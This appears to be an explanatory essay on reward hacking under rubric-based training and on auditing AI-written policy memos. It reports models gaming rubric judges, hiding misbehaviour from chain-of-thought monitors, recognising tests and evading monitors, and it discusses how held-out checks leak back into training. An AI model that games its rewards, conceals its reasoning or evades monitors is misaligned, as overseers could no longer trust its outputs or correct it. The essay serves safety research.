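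A much simpler method did better in medicine. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate a public set of answers, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, while coverage was about level with ProRubric's. The rubric was used only to choose between finished answers, so the model was never trained to raise a score. But imitation lowered results on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. On difficult science questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 12.0 points with imitation but gained about seven with reinforcement learning. A developer who needs only good memos might accept these losses.

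### A different part of the rubric at each step

A fixed rubric rewards a shortcut every time a model uses it. If "well organised" is in every rubric, a model that opens each answer with a tidy bulleted summary earns that credit on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent this by removing a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging compute.

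Randomly removing criteria changes how reliably the reward favours an answer, but not which answers it favours on average. Suppose two memos each lead the average of their set by 2 points, one because of a single criterion worth 2 points and the other because of four criteria worth half a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both leads shrink to 1 point on average. But the first memo loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only when all four criteria are removed, about one time in sixteen. Training should therefore reinforce a trick that satisfies one criterion less steadily than it reinforces broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

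GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training Qwen3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the model independently every 20 steps. None of the test prompts appeared in training, although the science test and the science training set both drew on the ResearchQA benchmark. With the full medical rubric, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table gives the scores from Claude at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

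| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout's largest late gain, 7 points, was in science. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so it slowed the later decline more than it raised the peak. Even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout, but finding the peak requires an independent judge or a substitute such as Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal. Dropout's advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

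Nearly every configuration had only one training run, so the gains of one or two points in medicine could be due to chance. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most. It ended 1.2 points below ordinary training, perhaps because it gave the most weight to criteria the model was learning to game.

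The improvements were largest on criteria that asked for analysis. In science, Claude judged that answers met 41.9% of criteria about comparisons after ordinary training and 55.9% after training with half the criteria removed. For criteria about limitations, the share rose from 52.4% to 64.8%. These criteria are close to what an auditor of reasoning looks for in a memo. Removing criteria did not help with citations, where Claude passed no more than 1% of criteria in any of these runs. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit that Claude rejected on about a third of the science criteria that the answers were graded on.

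Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. In one medical rubric, several criteria restated that a child's elbow injury becomes rare after age five. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight, so a shortcut that satisfies them usually still earns some reward. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and removes them together, which raises that chance to one in two. It improved Claude's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes.

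The memo's rubric has only five criteria, and Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three. The model would be scored on each criterion in most training steps, so it could still learn a trick for every one. Randomly removing criteria also can't add a missing one, such as a penalty for false statistics.

### Altering the evidence

Previous experiments found that models sometimes cite passages that had no influence on their answers. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions by searching several sources, and rewarded it partly for depending on what it found. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the passages it will use.

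The reward has three equal parts. One of them, the citation reward, gives a step +1 if its declaration is in the right format, lists passages only when the agent has called the results helpful, and refers to passages that the search returned, and −1 otherwise. This part checks only form, so an agent could earn all of it by calling every search helpful and citing the first result.

A second part tests whether the declaration depends on the passages. For one randomly chosen step in each answer, the researchers replace the text of every passage that the agent cited with text on an unrelated topic. They then compare q, the probability that the agent originally gave to "helpful", with q′, its probability after the change:

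reward when the agent said "helpful" = q − q′

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6. If it falls only to 0.85, the agent earns 0.05, which suggests the cited passages had little to do with the verdict. For a step the agent called unhelpful, the researchers insert an invented passage that looks relevant, and the reward is q′ − q. This also encourages the agent to cite everything it relied on, because an uncited passage stays in place and can keep the probability high.

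The last part scores the final answer. Early in training, it mostly rewards answers that GPT-4o-mini classifies as supported by the cited passages. As the agent gets more answers right, the weight shifts towards correctness.

Ma and colleagues compared their agent with one they trained from scratch on the same sources, with rewards only for format and correct answers. Their agent did better on all seven sets of test questions, by 4 to 11 points when a language model graded the answers. On F1, which measures word overlap with a known correct answer and needs no judge, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 7.6 points. Only two of the seven sets came from the same sources as the training questions. Their agent had also learned from examples written by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning, but a version trained only on those examples scored far lower, so the examples alone can't explain the result.

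These figures show that the answers improved, which is weaker evidence that the agent relies on its sources. The most direct evidence is a case in which the researchers replaced everything a search returned with the word "content". The comparison agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while their agent said the result was unhelpful and tried another tool. They report seeing this difference consistently across questions but don't give a rate. The comparison agent also made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages, so it rarely read beyond the snippets.

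The memo would need a stricter test. A passage on an unrelated topic is easy to spot, so the agent can earn the reward by recognising relevance, even if the content of a relevant passage never affects its conclusion. The reward also depends on the agent's verdict on the search, not on its recommendation. A better test would keep the evaluation on the right subject but change its finding, then check whether the memo's advice changes accordingly.

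If any change in the advice earned a reward, a model could learn to reverse itself whenever a number moves. In the earlier example, the programme was worth funding only if fewer than 440 participants would have found work anyway. If the altered source raised that estimate from 400 to 410, the memo should keep its recommendation, but if the source raised it to 450, the memo should reverse the recommendation. The reward could therefore credit a reversal only when the estimate is 440 or higher. The developer can calculate that threshold in this example, but few policy questions depend on one number.

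### Rewriting criteria that credit missing content

A criterion can also fail because of its wording. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to attend check-ups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

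To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini passed 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the pass rate by only about 11 points more than deleting generic statements. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of the required content, the true rates of undeserved credit would be somewhat lower.

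The MetaRubric method changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. The answer earns the lowest of the three scores, so one that scored 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.8 for support but 0.1 for content would earn 0.1. Each training prompt also has a second version in which one important fact is different, such as the patient's age, with a rubric to match, so a generic answer can't do well on both.

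After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Rewriting a rubric in response to a model's answers could slowly lower the standard to whatever the model already does. To prevent this, the method accepts a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts on a set of held-out answers closer to a reference panel's, and if a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

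Fan and Yoon tested MetaRubric on PubMedQA, which has an answer key and asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. MetaRubric raised accuracy on three models by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary training on a fixed rubric. The gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points on the other text benchmark, a difficult part of HealthBench judged by GPT-5.5. But each result comes from one training run, and other learning algorithms achieved much of the gain without MetaRubric. One scored 76.6% on PubMedQA with Qwen3-8B, compared with 76.8% for MetaRubric. Another did slightly better than MetaRubric on HealthBench with Qwen3-4B.

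The rewritten rubric had little value on its own. When Fan and Yoon restarted from the untrained Qwen3-4B and used the final rubric throughout, its HealthBench score rose only from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary training on the original rubric. The full method's gains seem to have come from adjusting the rubric to the model's current mistakes, so a developer couldn't publish the final version as a better audit for other models.

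### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model in training can find them. Their method, RubricArmor, gives one language model several roles. As an attacker, it writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. As a judge, it confirms that the fault is real and makes the answer substantially worse. It then revises the rubric, and the method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and the model, as a reviewer, judges the sound criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

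For the memo, the attacker might try to satisfy "Presents the strongest opposing view" with an objection about paperwork. The repaired criterion could then require an objection to the claim that the programme itself produces the jobs. This works only if the model that confirms faults can recognise a weak objection, which is the same judgment the training judge would otherwise make. But the confirming model runs for only a few rounds per rubric, while a training judge scores every answer in a training run, so a developer can use a much better model to confirm faults.

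The researchers tested their rubrics on nine sets of paired answers for which the better answer was known. GPT-4.1-mini, grading with RubricArmor's rubrics, preferred the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. When the example answers were written without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit it account for a good part of the improvement.

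These labels are independent of the rubric's authors, but the answers in the pairs didn't come from models trained to exploit the rubric. As with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B earlier, good performance on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a reward will remain reliable in training. Yang and colleagues also trained three models with the rubrics and report the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

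In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on answers that already score highly. They argue that training can raise scores while lowering quality because rewards can't tell excellent answers from merely great ones. They therefore write rubrics by comparing strong and varied answers, and report that this substantially reduces the problem. For the memo, that would mean comparing several good memos to find what the best one does, instead of comparing a good memo with a careless one.

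### Criteria against faults

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics contained few absence criteria, and one response is to add some. *Rubric Dropout* mentions a method called RIFL that adds the same set of negative criteria to every rubric, each targeting a known kind of failure. Somebody has to write these criteria, and they cover only the failures the writer thought of.

Under additive scoring, a model can also offset a penalty with points earned elsewhere. The memo's rubric deducts 2 points for a false statistic, so a memo that contains one but meets all five other criteria scores 10/12, the same as an accurate memo that lacks only the opposing view. If a judge accepts the paragraph about paperwork as the opposing view, the points for it cancel the penalty.

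*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment that kept additive scoring but tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, about the same as the 26.0 without these changes. The penalties applied to only 2.6% of the criteria, so this was a mild test, but answers also became less appropriate in science, where the rubrics already had negative weights.

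Adding a single broad criterion to every rubric had a clearer effect. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under additive scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric, with no loss of coverage. But the criterion is nearly the same as what the clinicians' criteria check, so the researchers don't count this as an improvement in the method.

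They also found that the training judge mostly used the new criterion to penalize length. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence instead raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures and rated about half of those on the untrained model's answers unjustified. A criterion like this would discourage padding in the retraining memo, but the memo might pass almost as often without its estimate of how many participants would have found work anyway.

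## Checks kept out of training

Developers can also leave some checks out of the reward, as Alice does when she asks strangers for a translation without advertising the prize. A developer could likewise hold out the test that reverses a source's finding to see whether the memo's advice changes. If its results have never shaped the model, the model has not been trained to pass the test without weighing the evidence. The panel that exposed the failures in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments was also a held-out check.

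### How a held-out check leaks back in

Developers run held-out checks to act on the results, and some of those actions feed the results back into training. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of the memo-writing model, with different data and settings, and runs the reversal test on each. Fifty weigh the evidence and pass, forty ignore it and fail, and ten ignore it but pass anyway, perhaps because they agree with whichever source comes last.

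If the developer discards the 40 that failed, 50 of the remaining 60 versions are sound, or 83%. The test has been useful, but running it again on those 60 would add nothing, since they all pass. Suppose the developer instead rewrites the training data of the 40 until they pass, and half of them learn to weigh evidence while the other half learn the shortcut. All 100 versions now pass, and 70 are sound. There are more sound versions than before, but the chance that a passing version ignores its evidence has risen from 17% to 30%.

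Discarding versions that fail a check leaks much less information about it than rewarding versions for passing. Choosing one version out of 100 reveals no more than seven yes-or-no answers would (log₂ 100 is about 6.6), while a training run like Mahmoud and colleagues' uses scores on tens of thousands of prompts. But the leak adds up if each generation of models inherits the data and settings of versions that passed.

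Korbak and colleagues describe this problem for the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Developers can use automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, because models that exploit a flaw in a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. When a monitor reveals such a flaw, developers would naturally repair the task. Although no reward depends on the monitor, Korbak and colleagues warn that these repairs might put "evolutionary pressure" on chains of thought over many training runs. Developers miss the flaws that models exploit without mentioning them, so silent exploitation is more likely to persist.

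Training pressure on the answer can also affect the chain of thought, since largely the same parameters produce both. If training rewards memos for listing assumptions, similar lists may start to appear in the chain of thought, where an auditor hoped to see how the model reached its recommendation. Raters can have a similar effect if they see the chain of thought, because reward models are trained on their preferences.

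Korbak and colleagues still want developers to act on checks kept out of training. They suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of a model if it becomes harder to monitor during training. This uses the check to choose between versions of the model, but the alternative is to ignore a warning.

OpenAI similarly counts signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses the counts when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run, according to its *How we measure alignment*. Pausing a run leaks very little information into training, but modifying it until the signs disappear is close to rewriting the data of the forty failed versions. When OpenAI's auditing agents find a new kind of failure, the company may also build a fixed test from it to compare models and try out fixes. Later results on that test are less independent of training.

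A model may also recognise a test that its developer has never trained it on. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about what an evaluator wanted, and was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it misjudged how often they would misbehave.

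### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends that automated graders, the models whose scores set the reward, should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It wants them to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits that would block further progress.

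Developers can easily break the rule on graders by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly supports OpenAI's analysis. Someone who saw only the models' answers would have had little chance of finding the mistake. A government that relies on a held-out check therefore has to trust the developer's account of what the graders saw, unless it uses a check that the developer has never had.

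The chain of thought may become less useful even if a developer follows the rule. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models had little control over this text, and took this as reassuring. By November, its researchers were less optimistic. As stand-ins for monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, they had measured how much a model can solve without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes.

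Models that predicted text better could solve more without a chain of thought, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase control. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

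Inc. Russia reports that the study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. But the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a later OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Goodhart's law can't fully explain this decline. A model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read, even if training never rewarded it for an innocent-looking chain of thought. In the memo's case, the model might weigh the costs and benefits of retraining without writing any of it down.

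Training might be able to preserve a check without rewarding models for passing it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer. The reward uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. The researchers tested this stage on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In principle, though, a model could make its chain of thought informative by stating its answer without giving the reasons.

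Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, do use a monitor during training. When the monitor flags an answer, the method confines what the model learns from that answer to a separate set of parameters, without lowering the reward. The developer deletes those parameters after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even reward hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

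### Secrecy, chance, variety and hindsight

People who design targets for schools, companies and universities have long had to stop staff from gaming them. Manheim discusses several features that make a metric harder to game, including secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the criteria afterwards. The table shows how each can reduce fairness, legibility (how easily people can understand what counts) or feedback.

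| Option | Fairness | Legibility | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the metric secret | People can't contest a standard they haven't seen | They must understand the goal without it | Each result helps them guess the metric |
| Randomise the metric or its weights | Equal work can earn unequal rewards | The rules seem more complicated | Rewards follow the work less closely |
| Use several different measures | Little direct cost | People may not know what to concentrate on | Evaluators have more data to gather |
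| Choose the criteria afterwards | Evaluators can favour the people they like | Each measure can stay simple | Results arrive late |

Some of these drawbacks matter less when the test is of a model rather than a person. Setting the scoring weights by lottery isn't unfair to a model, although companies competing to sell models to a government might object. Manheim counts slow feedback as a drawback because people need feedback to learn what their managers want, but a held-out check is meant to give the model no feedback.

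Secrecy works best if evaluators use a metric once and then replace it, as schools do when they write new exam questions each year. Manheim notes that even then, pupils who know what kinds of questions usually come up have an advantage. He also warns that managers may reveal the metric if the results affect how they are judged. A developer whose sales depend on passing a held-out check has a similar reason to find out what is in it.

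Manheim cautions that diversifying measures doesn't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils on more subjects, for example, doesn't stop them cheating. Similarly, five judges that only read the memo may all miss the same invented source. A better mixture would have one judge read the memo, another open its sources and a third run the reversal test.

Choosing criteria afterwards gives evaluators room to justify a decision they have already made. Manheim suggests limiting them to including or excluding parts of a metric that they announced in advance, and fixing the method of random choice beforehand. An auditor could publish 20 checks and draw four by lot once the developer has delivered the memos. If the model can fake any ten of the checks and fails the rest, the chance that it can fake all four is

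(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 4.3%

If a model can fake 18 of the checks on the list, it has a 63% chance of passing. The lottery therefore usually catches a model that has learned to fake half the list but often misses one that has learned to fake nearly all of it. Publishing the list also lets the developer train on every check.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An unpredictable check still needs an auditor who reports the result honestly. In Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested a different arrangement.

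They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new arrangement, in which auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from independent agencies then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements. The other plants kept the old system.

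Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the rule. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most 59/52, or about 1.13, so a pass was almost no evidence that a plant complied.

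Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a measure of how widely pollution varied across plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, it's unclear from the experiment how much each contributed.

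The Gujarat audit reports went to a regulator that could penalise the plants, so the audit wasn't a held-out check. It became informative anyway because the auditors no longer depended on the plants and somebody checked their readings. The plants' best response to an honest reading was to pollute less. For a model, fooling the audit may be easier than improving, because a judge that reads memos is easier to fool than an instrument in a chimney.

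AI companies still pay some of their own auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside experts, known as embedded evaluators, examine safety practices from inside the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

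Nobody appears to have tried Gujarat's arrangement on AI-written advice. Government departments that buy such advice could pay into a common fund, which would assign a randomly chosen judge to each memo and pay a second judge to repeat some of the audits.

### Planting flaws and counting catches

Duflo and colleagues could test the auditors because they could measure the same chimney twice. Nobody can measure the soundness of a five-year employment forecast that way, but auditors can find out how often an audit misses flaws by planting flaws themselves. Suppose experts choose 40 memos they have examined closely and consider sound, then make a copy of each with one serious flaw. In some copies they delete the estimate that 400 participants would have found work anyway. In others they cite an evaluation for the opposite of what it found. They then submit all 80 memos to the audit in mixed order.

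The catch rate is the share of flawed memos that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound memos that it flags. Together they give the likelihood ratio of a pass:

likelihood ratio = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − catch rate)

If the audit catches 32 of 40 flawed memos and wrongly flags 8 of 40 sound ones, the ratio of those rates is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Suppose the experts then repeat the exercise with sound and flawed memos written by a model trained on the same rubric. The last column assumes that half of all memos are sound.

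| Source of the memos | Flawed memos caught | Sound memos flagged | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a passing memo is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 4.0 | 80% |
| After training | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1.3 | 56% |

A flag remains useful after training, since 75% of flagged memos are flawed, compared with 80% before. But the sample is small. With 32 catches in 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 20%, the ratio in the first row could therefore range from 2.3 to 7.6. Auditors who want a precise figure need several hundred planted memos.

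Researchers have already run tests like this on AI-written answers, though not on whole policy memos. Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion required. In their test, GPT-4o-mini's pass rates imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14, close to the upper limit for Gujarat's auditors under the old system, and GPT-5.4-mini's imply a ratio of 1.36.

Britain's AI Security Institute used a simulation to measure how often a monitor misses violations by an AI agent. GPT-6.2 Astra read records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and failed to flag 19% of those that contained a violation, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When it also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Even if it raised no false alarms in the second case, a clean verdict would be just under twice as likely when there was no violation as when there was one (a likelihood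 ratio of 1/0.51).

OpenAI hasn't explained why the monitor did worse or how many records the comparison covered. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Exame also mentions other tests where reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed. A judge that also reads the model's explanation may not assess the retraining memo any better.

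The catch rate covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. An audit might catch every deleted estimate and still miss a shortcut that a model discovered in training, so the experts should also look for flaws in the trained model's own memos and plant copies of those. If a developer uses the planted flaws to improve the judge until it catches all 40, the catch rate no longer shows how well the judge will handle new flaws, and the experts will need another set.

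### Forecasts that resolve within a year

An audit that catches planted flaws may still fail to identify the memos with the best advice. Short-term forecasts can help test whether it does. The government will wait five years for the main result of the retraining programme, but within a year it will know how many people enrolled, how many dropped out and how many found work within three months of finishing. An auditor could ask the model for probabilities about these outcomes when it delivers the memo, calculate the Brier penalties once the results arrive, and see whether the forecasts accompanying memos that passed the audit were better than those accompanying memos that failed.

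Suppose the average penalty is 0.18 for memos that passed and 0.21 for memos that failed, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. This gap would suggest the audit detects something related to good judgment. If penalties typically vary by about 0.2 from one forecast to the next, an auditor needs roughly 700 forecasts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. With ten forecasts per memo, that means 70 memos that passed and 70 that failed. The auditor would need more memos than this because forecasts in the same memo often go wrong together.

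Training makes such a comparison slower because fewer memos fail. In the earlier example, the audit failed only 60 of 1,000 memos, so the auditor would need nearly 1,200 memos to find 70 failures. Comparing forecasts with the audit's scores instead of its pass or fail verdicts would make better use of the data, if the scores still varied.

The auditor should choose the questions, since a model that chose its own could pick trivial ones, such as whether the courses will take place in classrooms. Even with good questions, a model might forecast enrolment very well from past programmes but be unable to estimate how many participants would have found work anyway, even though the advice depends on that number. If the developer starts rewarding accurate forecasts, the model may improve at these questions faster than at the rest of the memo, which would make them a poorer test of the audit.

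No published study appears to have tested an audit of AI-written advice against forecasts whose outcomes are known. OpenAI used a similar design when it compared test results with models' later behaviour in real use, but that comparison concerned whether models respected warnings.
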